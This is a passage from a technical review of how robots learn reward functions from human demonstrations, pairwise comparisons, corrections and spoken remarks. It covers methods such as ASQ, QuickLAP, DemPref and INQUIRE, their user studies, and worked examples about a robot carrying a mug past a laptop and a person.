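Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated Jaco arm carrying a coffee cup. A program with known weights first gave 10 demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features, then gave up to five more that addressed the robot's question. To score the learned reward, the researchers averaged the true reward of the 20 test motions it ranked highest, normalised by the range of true rewards in the test set. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

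In one baseline, the robot asked about randomly chosen features before each new demonstration. In another, it made a random choice once and kept to it. An "oracle" version of ASQ was told which features the demonstrator had ignored, which showed how well the method could do with perfect detection.

ASQ did better than both random baselines whichever single feature the demonstrator ignored, and came close to the oracle. Its advantage held for all six pairs of ignored features but varied in size. When there were four irrelevant objects on the table and the language model removed them, ASQ matched or beat the baselines in every condition.

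The reward for height above the table was already high before any new demonstrations, because motions that were good on the other three features often happened to keep the cup low too. Neglecting a feature therefore doesn't always harm the robot's behaviour. A robot using ASQ would still ask about height, because the method detects missing evidence but doesn't test whether the gap would lead to a bad motion.

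The simulated person ignores a feature completely, then attends only to what the robot asks about. The researchers call this model conservative because a real person might keep some attention on the other features, which would make their demonstrations more informative. But the model also fits ASQ closely, because it matches the β lists that ASQ assumes and the reference distributions came from the same kind of simulated demonstrator. If a careful person has shaky hands, their demonstrations could vary more than those of a simulated person with β = 80, and ASQ might then ask about features they were already attending to.

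### Twelve people and a Franka arm

The twelve people who guided the real Franka arm knew that it should keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each participant gave three demonstrations per task under three conditions:

- *Unguided:* the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- *Rollout:* the robot first performed the task according to its current reward.
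- *Explanation:* the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, using a fixed sentence that the experimenter read aloud.

Each condition had two tasks. The robot lacked evidence about distance to the person in one and distance to the laptop in the other. The researchers used the same initial demonstrations for everyone, so the participants did not cause these gaps.

| Condition | Change in normalised reward |
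|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 |
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than either of the others (p < .001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test motions, but the explanation condition was the only one in which new demonstrations helped on average.

Merker and colleagues also checked how much of this came from the sentence and how much from the weighting, because the robot had used the separate β lists only in the explanation condition. Without those lists, the demonstrations from that condition changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the unguided ones. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183), although the explanation condition still tended to do best.

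This suggests that the weighting accounts for much of the benefit. The researchers argue that a real robot couldn't justify the weighting without giving an explanation, since it wouldn't know what the person was attending to. That is true of the new demonstrations. But the weighting also discounts what the initial demonstrations suggest about the neglected feature, and a robot could do that without an explanation as soon as it detected the neglect. The study compared full weighting with none, so it can't show which part of the weighting helped. With twelve people, it could also have missed a modest benefit from the sentence itself.

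The sentence changed what people attended to. In 23 of the 24 explanation tasks, participants reported emphasising the named feature, and in 12 of those they emphasised nothing else. After watching the robot, they missed the underspecified feature in 9 of 24 tasks, compared with 4 when they had no guidance. Seeing the robot's motion seems to have led some people to correct the wrong feature.

But people could know which feature to focus on without knowing what to do about it. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and brought the mug closer than they had in the other conditions. The average distance hardly changed, but participants differed more from one another. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to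 0.099 with an explanation. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a visualisation of the intended behaviour along with the name of the feature.

The explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, which participants rated at 25.6 out of 100 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout (p = .480). Participants didn't clearly prefer explanations either. Five chose them as their favourite, five chose rollouts and two chose no guidance. One participant who liked rollouts found it easier to make a small change to an existing motion, while another preferred no guidance because knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more".

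The study also did not test the detection method on people, because the explanation always named the right feature. If ASQ had flagged the laptop by mistake, it would have discounted good evidence about the laptop and kept misleading evidence about the person.

### Indifference or neglect?

High variance in a feature shows that the demonstrations don't follow a consistent preference about it, but not why. In the four-path mug example, the indifferent demonstrator (weights A) and the neglectful one (weights C) both avoid their own bodies in half of their motions. The variance of that feature is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both, so comparing it with any reference distribution gives the same result for both.

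To deal with this, ASQ first uses the language model to remove features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The new demonstrations are meant to resolve the rest. If the robot asks about the mug's distance from the person, the demonstrator with weights C should start keeping the mug away from themselves, while the one with weights A should continue to vary that distance.

The second step depends on people who don't care about a feature continuing to act that way after the robot has drawn their attention to it. They might instead assume the feature matters because the robot asked about it, and demonstrate a preference they don't have. The user study can't show how often this happens, because the researchers told every participant to care about all four features.

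The filter can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a bowl is an heirloom, and its owner wants the robot to keep away from it. A typical person carrying coffee wouldn't worry about a bowl, so the language model would probably remove distance from the bowl as a feature. If the owner also neglected that feature in their demonstrations, ASQ would never ask about it.

High variance can also result from a preference that depends on the situation. Someone who keeps the mug far from an open laptop but doesn't mind it passing near a closed one will produce widely varying distances even when demonstrating carefully. PLGA, the method from Peng and colleagues that detects unstated preferences, treats such variation as a sign that the person cares about something. ASQ pools all the demonstrations and could mistake this person for an inattentive one. Its question might still help, but not if the answer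 has to be expressed as a single weight on distance to the laptop.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. Human learners also ask this question. Cakmak and Thomaz let twelve people ask questions while learning tasks from videos in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012). The participants asked about a feature of the task in 82% of their questions, and in 28% of those they asked directly whether the feature mattered.

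In the mug example, the demonstrator with weights A would answer no and the one with weights C would answer yes, so the answers distinguish two people whose movements are identical. The answer concerns θᵢ directly instead of the product βᵢθᵢ. After a no, the robot could set the weight to zero and skip the extra demonstrations, which took about 17 seconds each in the explanation condition. A yes would still leave open how much the feature matters and whether the person wants more or less of it. People may also say yes too readily, since few would tell a robot that it doesn't matter how close hot coffee comes to them.

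### When features vary together

ASQ scores each variance separately and multiplies the results, which assumes that the variances are independent once the robot knows which features the person attended to. The researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

When features are correlated, a robot can miss that a demonstrator is neglecting one of them. In the original mug scene, where the two distances always change together, a demonstrator with the weights C takes the wide path 88% of the time whether they attend only to the laptop, with β = (4, 0), or to both features, with β = (2, 2). In both cases, each feature has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.11. The robot therefore cannot tell that a demonstrator who attends only to the laptop is neglecting their own distance, and it may have no reason to ask until the person moves to the other side of the table.

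The reference distributions don't solve this problem. Some simulated demonstrators who ignore the person's distance attend to the laptop, so in this scene their variances overlap with those of demonstrators who attend to the person. This overlap rightly makes the robot less confident in its diagnosis. But because the method analyzes one feature at a time, it can't detect that the two distances moved together. Covariance, which measures how two features vary together, would reveal this, and the robot could then ask for a demonstration with the laptop and the person on opposite sides of the table.

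Correlation can also make the robot too confident. If a person ignores two distances that always change together, the robot treats one source of variation as two independent pieces of evidence. It may then request demonstrations about both, even though the person cannot show which one matters in that scene.

### Answering with a choice instead

People could answer ASQ only by giving more demonstrations, which is an odd request when their first ones fell short. Merker and colleagues proposed adding language and comparative judgements, and have since tried comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose pairwise comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person attended to, discards what it inferred about the underspecified ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair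 of motions with the highest information gain. Before the person answers, the robot can tell them which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it.

Twelve new participants each answered ten comparisons per task in simulation, with and without this revised belief, and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together (p = .002 for the interaction). Explanations also made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17, unlike in the study with demonstrations. Choosing between two motions takes little physical effort, so a reduction in mental effort may be easier to detect. Participants still showed no significant preference for explanations (p = .231).

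The evidence for the spoken sentence is stronger here than in the first study, but it has the same complication. After an explanation, the method assumes that the person's choice depends only on the named feature, so the robot also interprets the answer differently. Both studies used the correct diagnosis throughout. In simulations where the robot made its own diagnosis, it sometimes wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrator had attended to. Its reward was then worse than the oracle's until the comparisons replaced the evidence it had discarded.

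Focusing people on one feature also stops helping after a while. When only one feature was underspecified in the simulations, the reward improved over the first few explained comparisons and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about the named feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. The researchers suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway would confuse people.

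## How can demonstrations, comparisons and language be combined in one estimate?

A robot may have one guided motion, one answer to a question and one remark about the laptop. To learn a single reward from them, it has to put these three kinds of evidence on a common scale. There are three main ways to do this. In the Bayesian approach, the robot has a probability model for each kind of input and multiplies the probabilities. A second approach trains one neural network on all the inputs. A third gives the inputs together to a language model, which proposes features or weights.

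### Treating every input as a choice

DemPref already multiplies probabilities for demonstrations and comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the idea to many other inputs by treating each one as a choice the person made, often without noticing. The robot needs to know which options the person had and which motion each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping from options to motions the grounding. The robot then applies the Boltzmann-rational model to the rewards of those motions:

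| Input | Options the person had | What the robot scores | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration τ | Every motion they could have shown | The motion itself | exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′)), over all motions |
| Comparison, τ₁ over τ₂ | The two motions shown | The chosen motion | exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))) |
| Correction Δq | Every push they could have given | The robot's own motion τ_R, bent by the push | exp(βR(τ_R + A⁻¹Δq)) / Σ exp(βR(τ_R + A⁻¹Δq′)), over all pushes |
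| Sentence ℓ | Every sentence they could have said | The average over G(ℓ), the motions that fit the sentence | exp(β · average R over G(ℓ)) / Σ exp(β · average R over G(ℓ′)), over all sentences |

To correct the robot, a person shifts the arm by Δq at one moment. The matrix A⁻¹ then spreads that shift smoothly over the rest of the motion, leaving the endpoints in place.

The same method covers inputs that don't look like choices. For example, someone who switches the robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off stands for the motion so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the motion the robot had planned. The robot can therefore treat being switched off as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping to the planned motion.

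For every input except a comparison, the robot has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can worsen the robot's estimate of the reward.

If the inputs are independent of one another once the reward is known, the robot can multiply their likelihoods:

P(all inputs | θ) = P(demonstration | θ) × P(comparison | θ) × P(sentence | θ)

Each factor has its own β. The factors are probably not independent when the person makes a remark to explain a choice. The kind of input a person chooses can also be informative. If they hit the off switch rather than push the robot or make a remark, this suggests that the robot was about to do something bad.

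### The mug example with all three inputs

The demonstration along the wide path left A (only the laptop matters), B (only the person matters) and C (both matter equally) at 1/3 each. In the new scene, the person chooses the path that keeps the mug away from the laptop but passes close to them. They then say "watch the laptop". Suppose the probability of that remark is 0.9 under A, 0.1 under B and 0.5 under C:

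| Candidate | Likelihood of the demonstration | Likelihood of the choice | Belief after both | Likelihood of the sentence | Belief after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: laptop only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| B: person only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C: both | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The order of the inputs doesn't matter because the robot combines them only by multiplication. The sentence has almost exactly the same effect as a second identical choice would have.

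The robot still assigns a 25% probability that the person's distance matters, but this hardly affects what it should do in the new scene. Averaged over the belief, the weights are 0.87 for the laptop and 0.13 for the person, so the robot carries the mug past the person. That path is better under A and no worse than the other under C. The remaining uncertainty would matter if the robot could also keep clear of the person, but only by giving up something else they care about, such as keeping the mug low.

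### Why the sentence is the hard case

The sentence likelihoods of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 follow from Jeon and colleagues' formula if the only other possible remark is "watch out for me" and β is 2.2 for language. But they also depend on the scene. The table below applies the same formula, with the same β, to the three versions of the mug scene:

| Paths in the scene | Paths that fit "watch the laptop" | Paths that fit "watch out for me" | Likelihood of "watch the laptop" under A, B, C |
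|---|---|---|---|
| New scene: (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.90, 0.10, 0.50 |
| All four combinations | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Original scene: (0, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

In the original scene, the robot learns nothing from the remark. Both sentences fit only the wide path, so once the robot has translated them into motions, it can't tell them apart and loses the fact that the person named the laptop. To keep that information, the robot has to connect the sentence to motions that the scene doesn't allow, or directly to the features.

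*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar loss of information in flight booking. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" asks for a particular flight but may also reveal a general preference for the airline. The paper's model considers both reasons for choosing those words. It inferred people's rewards more accurately than an earlier approach that turned the sentence into an action and then applied IRL to it.

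The robot also needs a list of sentences the person might have said, and it has no way to generate one comparable to sampling motions from a simulator. The list matters because a sentence gets part of its meaning from the alternatives. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues' formula produces this kind of inference, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning, by dividing by the scores of the other sentences.

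The formula is worse at interpreting what the person left out. If "watch both of us" is a third option in the scene with four paths, hearing "watch the laptop" lowers the belief in C only from 0.33 to 0.32. Someone with weights A loses nothing by asking the robot to avoid both, so the formula predicts they will say "watch both of us" as often as "watch the laptop", though real people probably don't ask for things they don't care about.

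### Connecting sentences to features

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, avoid listing sentences. Their program extracts two things from a remark: its sentiment ζ, a number for how positive or negative it is, and a list f of the features it refers to. It then assumes that

ζ = θ·f + random noise

and updates a Gaussian belief about θ by Bayesian linear regression. What goes into f depends on the kind of remark:

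- *Evaluative* remarks, such as "Good job", refer to what the robot just did, so f contains the feature values of its last motion.
- *Imperative* remarks, such as "You should have gone to the living room", refer to another action, so f contains the feature values of that action.
- *Descriptive* remarks, such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", name features directly.

In the mug example, praise after the wide path gives f = (1, 1), so the robot again learns only about the sum θ₁ + θ₂. A descriptive remark about the laptop gives f = (1, 0), so the robot learns about θ₁ alone, whichever paths are available.

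Sumers and colleagues studied which kinds of remarks people use by having 104 pairs play a computer game. One player collected coloured shapes, and the other, who knew what the shapes were worth, taught the first by chat. Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers began with descriptions and moved towards praise and criticism as the learner improved. People may therefore give a robot fewer descriptions once it behaves well in familiar scenes, even though descriptions best separate correlated features.

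The researchers then had 148 new teachers train one of three programs. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal: uses only the stated sentiment and features | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier chats | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic: also interprets what the teacher leaves out | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program treats a neutral mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowers the weight of every feature the teacher didn't mention. These two rules brought it close to human performance, although the human learners had the advantage of seeing their scores.

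The rules work better for the game than for the mug. "Watch the laptop" has no obvious sentiment, so the program would count it as praise for the laptop feature. That is correct if the feature measures distance from the laptop, but if it measures closeness, the robot would learn the opposite of what the person meant. The second rule also treats silence as evidence, which is a mistake if C is right.

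### Adding a sentence to a push

QuickLAP, the method for learning from corrections made while a robot or car is moving, gives the job of interpreting the sentence to a language model. Abi Nader and colleagues don't try to model how people choose their words. The language model reads the remark together with the feature changes caused by the push, and estimates how far the person wants each weight to move. QuickLAP treats this estimate as a noisy measurement. The updated weight for feature i is:

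θᵢ + (σᵢ² Δφᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ σᵢ² + 1)

Here Δφᵢ is the change in the feature caused by the push, and μᵢ is the weight change the language model proposes. The variance σᵢ² is small when the language model is confident. Λᵢ measures how strongly the weight is held to its old value, and is low for features the language model marks as relevant.

Suppose the robot starts along the direct path and the person pushes the arm onto the wide one, so Δφ = (1, 1). In this example, Λ is 1 for relevant features and 100 for the others:

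| What the person says | Proposed change μ | Variance σ² | Change in laptop weight | Change in person weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| "Stay away!" | (0.3, 0.3) | (1, 1) | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| "Watch the laptop" | (0.8, 0) | (0.25, 100) | +0.84 | +0.01 |

When the remark is vague, the push has more influence and both weights rise. When it is specific, the language model's proposal mostly determines the laptop's weight, and the weight for the person barely changes. What the remark leaves out affects the estimate less here than in the pragmatic program.

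QuickLAP uses Bayes' rule but carries only the most probable weights from one correction to the next. It sets the variance afresh each time according to what the language model marks as relevant, so the robot doesn't grow more certain as corrections accumulate. QuickLAP could not represent a probability of 0.75 for A and 0.24 for C.

Fifteen non-experts tested QuickLAP by correcting a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP learned the target weights more accurately than a steering-only version (p = .040), and participants ranked it higher (p = .022). They also found it easier to understand and more collaborative, but not significantly easier to use, perhaps because speaking while steering takes some effort.

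### Training one network on every input

A Bayesian robot needs to know the features in advance. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do without them by training a neural network that takes the state and outputs a reward. They turn every input into comparisons:

| Input | Motion treated as better | Motion treated as worse |
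|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The guided motion | Random smooth deformations of it |
| Correction | The corrected segment | The robot's original segment, and random deformations of the corrected one |
| Comparison | The motion the person preferred | The other motion |

For each pair, the network's loss is −log P(better motion beats worse motion), where the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability. The total loss is the sum over all three kinds of input. The researchers train three networks on the same data, and if the networks rank two motions differently, the robot can ask the person which is better. The robot chooses its own motion by searching for the trajectory with the highest learned reward, which avoids running reinforcement learning's trial and error near a person.

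The artificial comparisons let a network learn from very few inputs, but the person never judged them. If someone demonstrates the wide path, the robot generates some variations that bend towards the laptop and others towards the person. It counts both as worse, so it will tend to conclude that both distances matter, even if the person has the weights A. It also counts a variation that takes the mug farther from the laptop as worse, although the person might like it better. The variations provide the variety that the original scene lacked, but the robot labels them by assuming that the demonstration was better than any similar motion.

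Mehta and Losey first used simulated people to test whether combining inputs helps. A simulated Franka arm had to carry coffee close to the table in one task and away from a laptop in another, and it received six inputs per run. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, its regret was lower than with six inputs of any one kind or three each of any two kinds (p < .05). It also did about as well as Jeon and colleagues' Bayesian method, which was given the right features (p = .548 for the difference). This suggests that Mehta and Losey's network performed little worse for not having the features on these tasks, though the test used 15 simulated people and doesn't prove the two methods equal.

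In the user study, 15 people taught a real Franka arm by pushing and guiding it. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep away from the user, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each participant taught the same task with four methods and gave each method six inputs:

| Method | Inputs | Regret compared with the unified method |
|---|---|---|
| Unified method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons | – |
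| Behaviour cloning, which imitates the person's motions | 6 demonstrations | Significantly higher only on keeping away from the user |
| Adversarial IRL | 6 demonstrations | Significantly higher on all three tasks |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons | Significantly higher on all three tasks |

Participants judged that the unified method had learned the task better than each of the others (p < .05). They also preferred it to adversarial IRL and the Atari method, but their preference for it over behaviour cloning was not significant (p = .353). Teaching time may have influenced them, because teaching took about 10 minutes with the unified method and behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two. They did not find the unified method easier to use.

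The study shows that the complete system works with untrained people on a physical arm. Because the four methods also differ in how they learn, the study doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing inputs, which only the simulation tested.

### Weighting the inputs

Adding the losses together does not determine how much each kind of input should count. In Mehta and Losey's method, this depends on how many comparisons the designer draws from each kind, and they gave all three equal importance. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, object to setting these weights by hand. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each action. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, as in the Bayesian route, and training fits all the likelihoods together.

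To add a kind of feedback, a designer writes down how likely people are to give it under a given reward. For an emergency stop, Baur and colleagues use:

P(stop at step t, if not stopped before) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σₖ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ Δₖ)

Here Δₖ is how much worse the robot's action at step k was than the best available action. The sum runs over all steps so far, ρ reduces the influence of older mistakes, and a larger λ means a less patient supervisor. The robot can use the stop directly, without first turning it into a comparison.

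In simulated benchmarks, learning from several kinds of feedback together worked better than learning from one. Part of the weighting problem remains, because each likelihood contains a number, such as β or λ, that determines how strongly its feedback counts. A wrong value can distort the result much as a badly chosen weight would. MAVRL has no likelihood for sentences.

### Letting a language model read everything

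A designer can give a language model a new kind of input by adding it to the prompt, without defining a likelihood or constructing artificial comparisons. ELEMENTAL, for example, uses a language model to write features from a task description and images of a demonstration. When Chen and colleagues removed the images, scores fell on all nine tasks, and the score for opening a cabinet fell from 0.36 to zero. Scores were also lower on every task when the demonstration was described as lists of numbers instead of shown in images.

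But it is less clear whether the model was interpreting the demonstration. The researchers also tried replacing the images with pictures of random behaviour, such as a humanoid falling over. Scores were lower than with the proper images on eight tasks, but higher than with no images on five. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model what the robot looks like. IRL used the good demonstrations in every version, so the test concerns only the features.

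A language model can also propose the weights. Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with a version of QuickLAP in which the language model's prompt included the effect of the push, but the update used only the change the model proposed. This version did about as well as the full method in simulation, and results were similar for 12 expert users who corrected a Franka robot. With the 15 non-experts, however, the full method was more accurate (p = .015). The simulated remarks referred to features, as in "avoid the obstacle", whereas the non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. When the language model's confidence about such a remark is low, the full method relies more on the push.

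This is the most direct evidence here on whether a language model should combine the inputs. A language model seems better at interpreting a sentence than at deciding how much weight to give it. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. About 80% of the feature code GPT-4o wrote for ELEMENTAL ran on the first attempt, compared with less than 50% of the complete reward functions it wrote for Eureka.

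### Choosing a route

| | Bayesian | Learned | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Few inputs per person, because only the weights are unknown | Six inputs plus artificial comparisons for simple arm tasks | A large pretrained model, and for ELEMENTAL five demonstrations and a simulator |
| Features known in advance | Yes | No, but the network can use them if available | No for ELEMENTAL; yes for QuickLAP |
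| Stated uncertainty | A probability for every candidate reward | Disagreement between networks, or a learned variance | None for ELEMENTAL; a confidence score for QuickLAP |
| Adding a channel | Requires a likelihood | Requires a likelihood or a way to make comparisons | Requires a change to the prompt |

The Bayesian approach suits a robot that must learn one person's preferences from a handful of inputs, provided the features include what that person cares about. Its full probability distribution over possible preferences also shows what remains uncertain, such as whether the person's distance from the mug matters. The learned approach is a better fit when nobody can list the features in advance, but several networks can give the same wrong answer, especially if they are trained on the same artificial comparisons.

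Adding a channel is easiest with a language model, but checking how the model uses it is harder. QuickLAP's update relies on the model's confidence scores being reasonably accurate, so the weights would change a lot if the model misread something with high confidence. ELEMENTAL is also slow, averaging about 168 minutes per task compared with 68 for Eureka, mainly because it has to run the robot in simulation to adjust the weights.

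QuickLAP uses a language model to interpret the user's sentence and Bayes' rule to weigh it against the user's push. Masked IRL uses a language model to guide the training of a neural reward function.

### Has anyone combined all three on a real robot?

A limited literature search found no system that learns a single reward on a physical robot from people's demonstrations, comparisons and language. Mehta and Losey's system comes closest in physical interaction, but it doesn't use language. QuickLAP uses language and physical corrections, but not comparisons. Freeform Preference Learning used demonstrations and comparisons of named qualities on a real robot arm, but it doesn't estimate a single reward.

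Demonstrations, comparisons and language could be combined by multiplying DemPref's terms for the first two by QuickLAP's Gaussian term for a sentence, since both methods assume a weighted sum of known features. We still lack evidence that adding language would be worthwhile. In Mehta and Losey's simulation, three kinds of input did better than two, but the third was a physical correction, which is much easier to connect to a motion than a sentence is.

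## Which kind of question should the robot ask next, and when should it stop?

A robot that can learn from demonstrations, comparisons and language has to decide which to ask for next, and every request takes the person's time. DemPref fixes the order in advance, with demonstrations first and then comparisons that the robot chooses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot learns at least as much this way as it would in the reverse order.

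### Why DemPref starts with demonstrations

The proof measures learning as information about the reward weights θ:

1. The total is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the answers add to it.
2. If the robot already has the demonstrations, it can pick the questions that add most to them. If it asks beforehand, it has to pick without them, so its questions should add no more.
3. Once the robot has a given set of demonstrations and answers, it makes no difference which came first. Asking early therefore can't yield a higher total.

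Bıyık and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that a demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it. The proof requires that people demonstrate the same way whether or not the robot has asked them anything. This is doubtful, because in the user study of ASQ, naming a feature changed what people emphasised in their demonstrations. Someone who was watching only the laptop may give a much more useful demonstration after a question about their own distance from the mug.

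Step 2 is true by definition for a single question, because the robot picks the one with the highest information gain. It may not hold for several questions, because DemPref looks only one question ahead and the best question now may not belong to the best pair of questions.

In an invented example, a robot starts with 14 equally likely candidates for the reward. A demonstration shows that the true one is among six of them, numbered 1 to 6, which are still equally likely, and rules out the other eight. The robot may ask two of the three questions below, and the person makes no mistakes. If the true reward were one of the other eight, the person would always answer no to X, and their answers to Y and Z would be evenly spread over the four combinations.

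| Question | Candidates among the six that imply "yes" | Gain before the demonstration (bits) | Gain after it leaves the six (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1, 2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Z | 1, 3 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

After the demonstration, the robot asks X because it has the highest gain, then Y or Z, and learns 1.46 bits on average. Y and Z together would have yielded 1.79 bits. A robot that asks before the demonstration chooses Y and Z, because at that point one answer to X looks more likely than the other. If the demonstration leaves the eight candidates instead, the order makes no difference. So asking before the demonstration yields 0.14 bits more on average, which contradicts the theorem.

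The example is contrived, so it shows that the theorem can fail for a series of questions, but not that it often does. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that choosing one question at a time by information gain has no guarantee for the whole series.

They also tested the order in simulation, on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks and on an abstract control problem. In one condition, the robot received a demonstration and then asked 15 comparison questions. In the other, it asked the questions first, and after each one the researchers measured the effect of adding the demonstration at that point. Over 100 random rewards per task, demonstrating first was consistently slightly better, with the smallest advantage on Fetch. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm than delaying it, especially during the early questions.

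Whether the robot gets a demonstration therefore seems to matter more than when it gets one. The researchers used only one demonstration because, with more, the order mattered very little. The simulated demonstrator also behaved the same way before and after the questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether questions improve a person's demonstrations.

### When another question isn't worth asking

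To decide when to stop, DemPref gives each question Q a cost c(Q) and looks for the question with the highest net value:

net value = information gain − c(Q)

The robot stops when even the best question has a negative net value. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal. They argue that the answers to several questions can't contain more information in total than the sum of what each would provide alone, so if every question has a negative net value, asking more questions only adds to the loss.

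This works for a list that the robot draws up in advance, but DemPref chooses each question after the last answer. Suppose there are again six equally likely candidates, and the robot counts 0.93 bits against each question it asks. One question separates candidates 1–4 from 5 and 6, and another separates 1 and 2 from the rest. Each yields 0.92 bits. A third separates 5 from the rest and yields 0.65. No question yields 0.93 bits, so under the rule the robot should stop. But if it asks the question about 1–4 anyway, one of the other two will then split the remaining candidates in half and yield a full bit. Together the two questions yield 1.92 bits, more than the 1.86 counted against them. The loss from stopping too early is small here, and the rule still seems a sensible approximation.

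Choosing c(Q) is harder. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it could reflect how long a person needs to answer, how many similar questions they have already seen, or how easy the question is to interpret. It should also include the time people spend waiting for the robot to generate a question. But information gain is measured in bits, so a designer who wants to include time has to decide how many bits a minute is worth.

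The researchers avoided this decision in their experiments. They used a cost that was lower when two motions differed mainly in one feature, plus a constant ε. They used 100 simulated users to find the value of ε at which the rule would have stopped each user's session once learning had levelled off. With 100 new users, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This shows that the rule can detect when learning slows down, but it doesn't show whether a person would have wanted to stop sooner.

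### Choosing among four kinds of question

DemPref never goes back to ask for another demonstration. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, let the robot choose the kind of question each time, as well as its content. It can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a critique, in which the person simply calls a motion good or bad. Each answer divides motions into better and worse ones:

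| Question | Treated as better | Treated as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The motion the person showed | All other sampled motions |
| Comparison | The motion the person picked | The other one |
| Correction | The motion as the person changed it | The robot's original motion |
| Critique, "good" | The robot's motion | All other sampled motions |
| Critique, "bad" | All other sampled motions | The robot's motion |

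The probability of an answer follows the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(answer | θ) = Σ exp(β θ·φ(τ)) over the better motions / Σ exp(β θ·φ(τ)) over all the motions in that row

For critiques, the method uses the average score of the other motions, since their sum would grow with the size of the sample. Because the same formula covers all four kinds of question, the robot can compare their information gains directly. It samples random motions from its current state, finds the best question of each kind, asks the best of those, and refits the weights to all the answers so far.

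INQUIRE can also take effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assign illustrative effort scores of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a critique. The robot divides each question's information gain by the logarithm of its effort score, so the divisor for a demonstration is only 1.9 times that for a critique, even though its score is four times as high.

The logarithm also makes the ranking depend on the units of cost. Suppose a critique would yield 0.20 bits and a demonstration 0.35. With costs of 5 and 20, the critique scores higher (0.124 to 0.117). If the designer measures the same costs in units a tenth of the size, they become 50 and 200, and the demonstration scores higher (0.066 to 0.051). Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this. Either ratio can rank questions but can't determine when the robot should stop asking, and INQUIRE asks a fixed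 number.

### What INQUIRE achieved

The researchers tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems. The robot had to estimate a list of eight numbers directly, control a simple dynamical system, land a spacecraft, or place toppings on a pizza. The dynamical system had eight weights, and the spacecraft and pizza problems had four each. The robot asked 20 questions per run. The starting state changed with each question or, in the static condition, stayed the same. The baselines were DemPref, which used three demonstrations and then comparisons, and robots that could ask only one kind of question.

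INQUIRE learned best on average across the problems, and its lead was clearest in the static condition. In that condition, repeated demonstrations from the same state are nearly identical, so a robot that can switch to another kind of question has an advantage.

When all questions had the same cost, INQUIRE usually began with one demonstration and then asked for comparisons, the same order DemPref uses. On the spacecraft task, it occasionally went back to demonstrations. In the problem with eight numbers, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons. With the costs included, it asked for more critiques, but at different stages in different problems.

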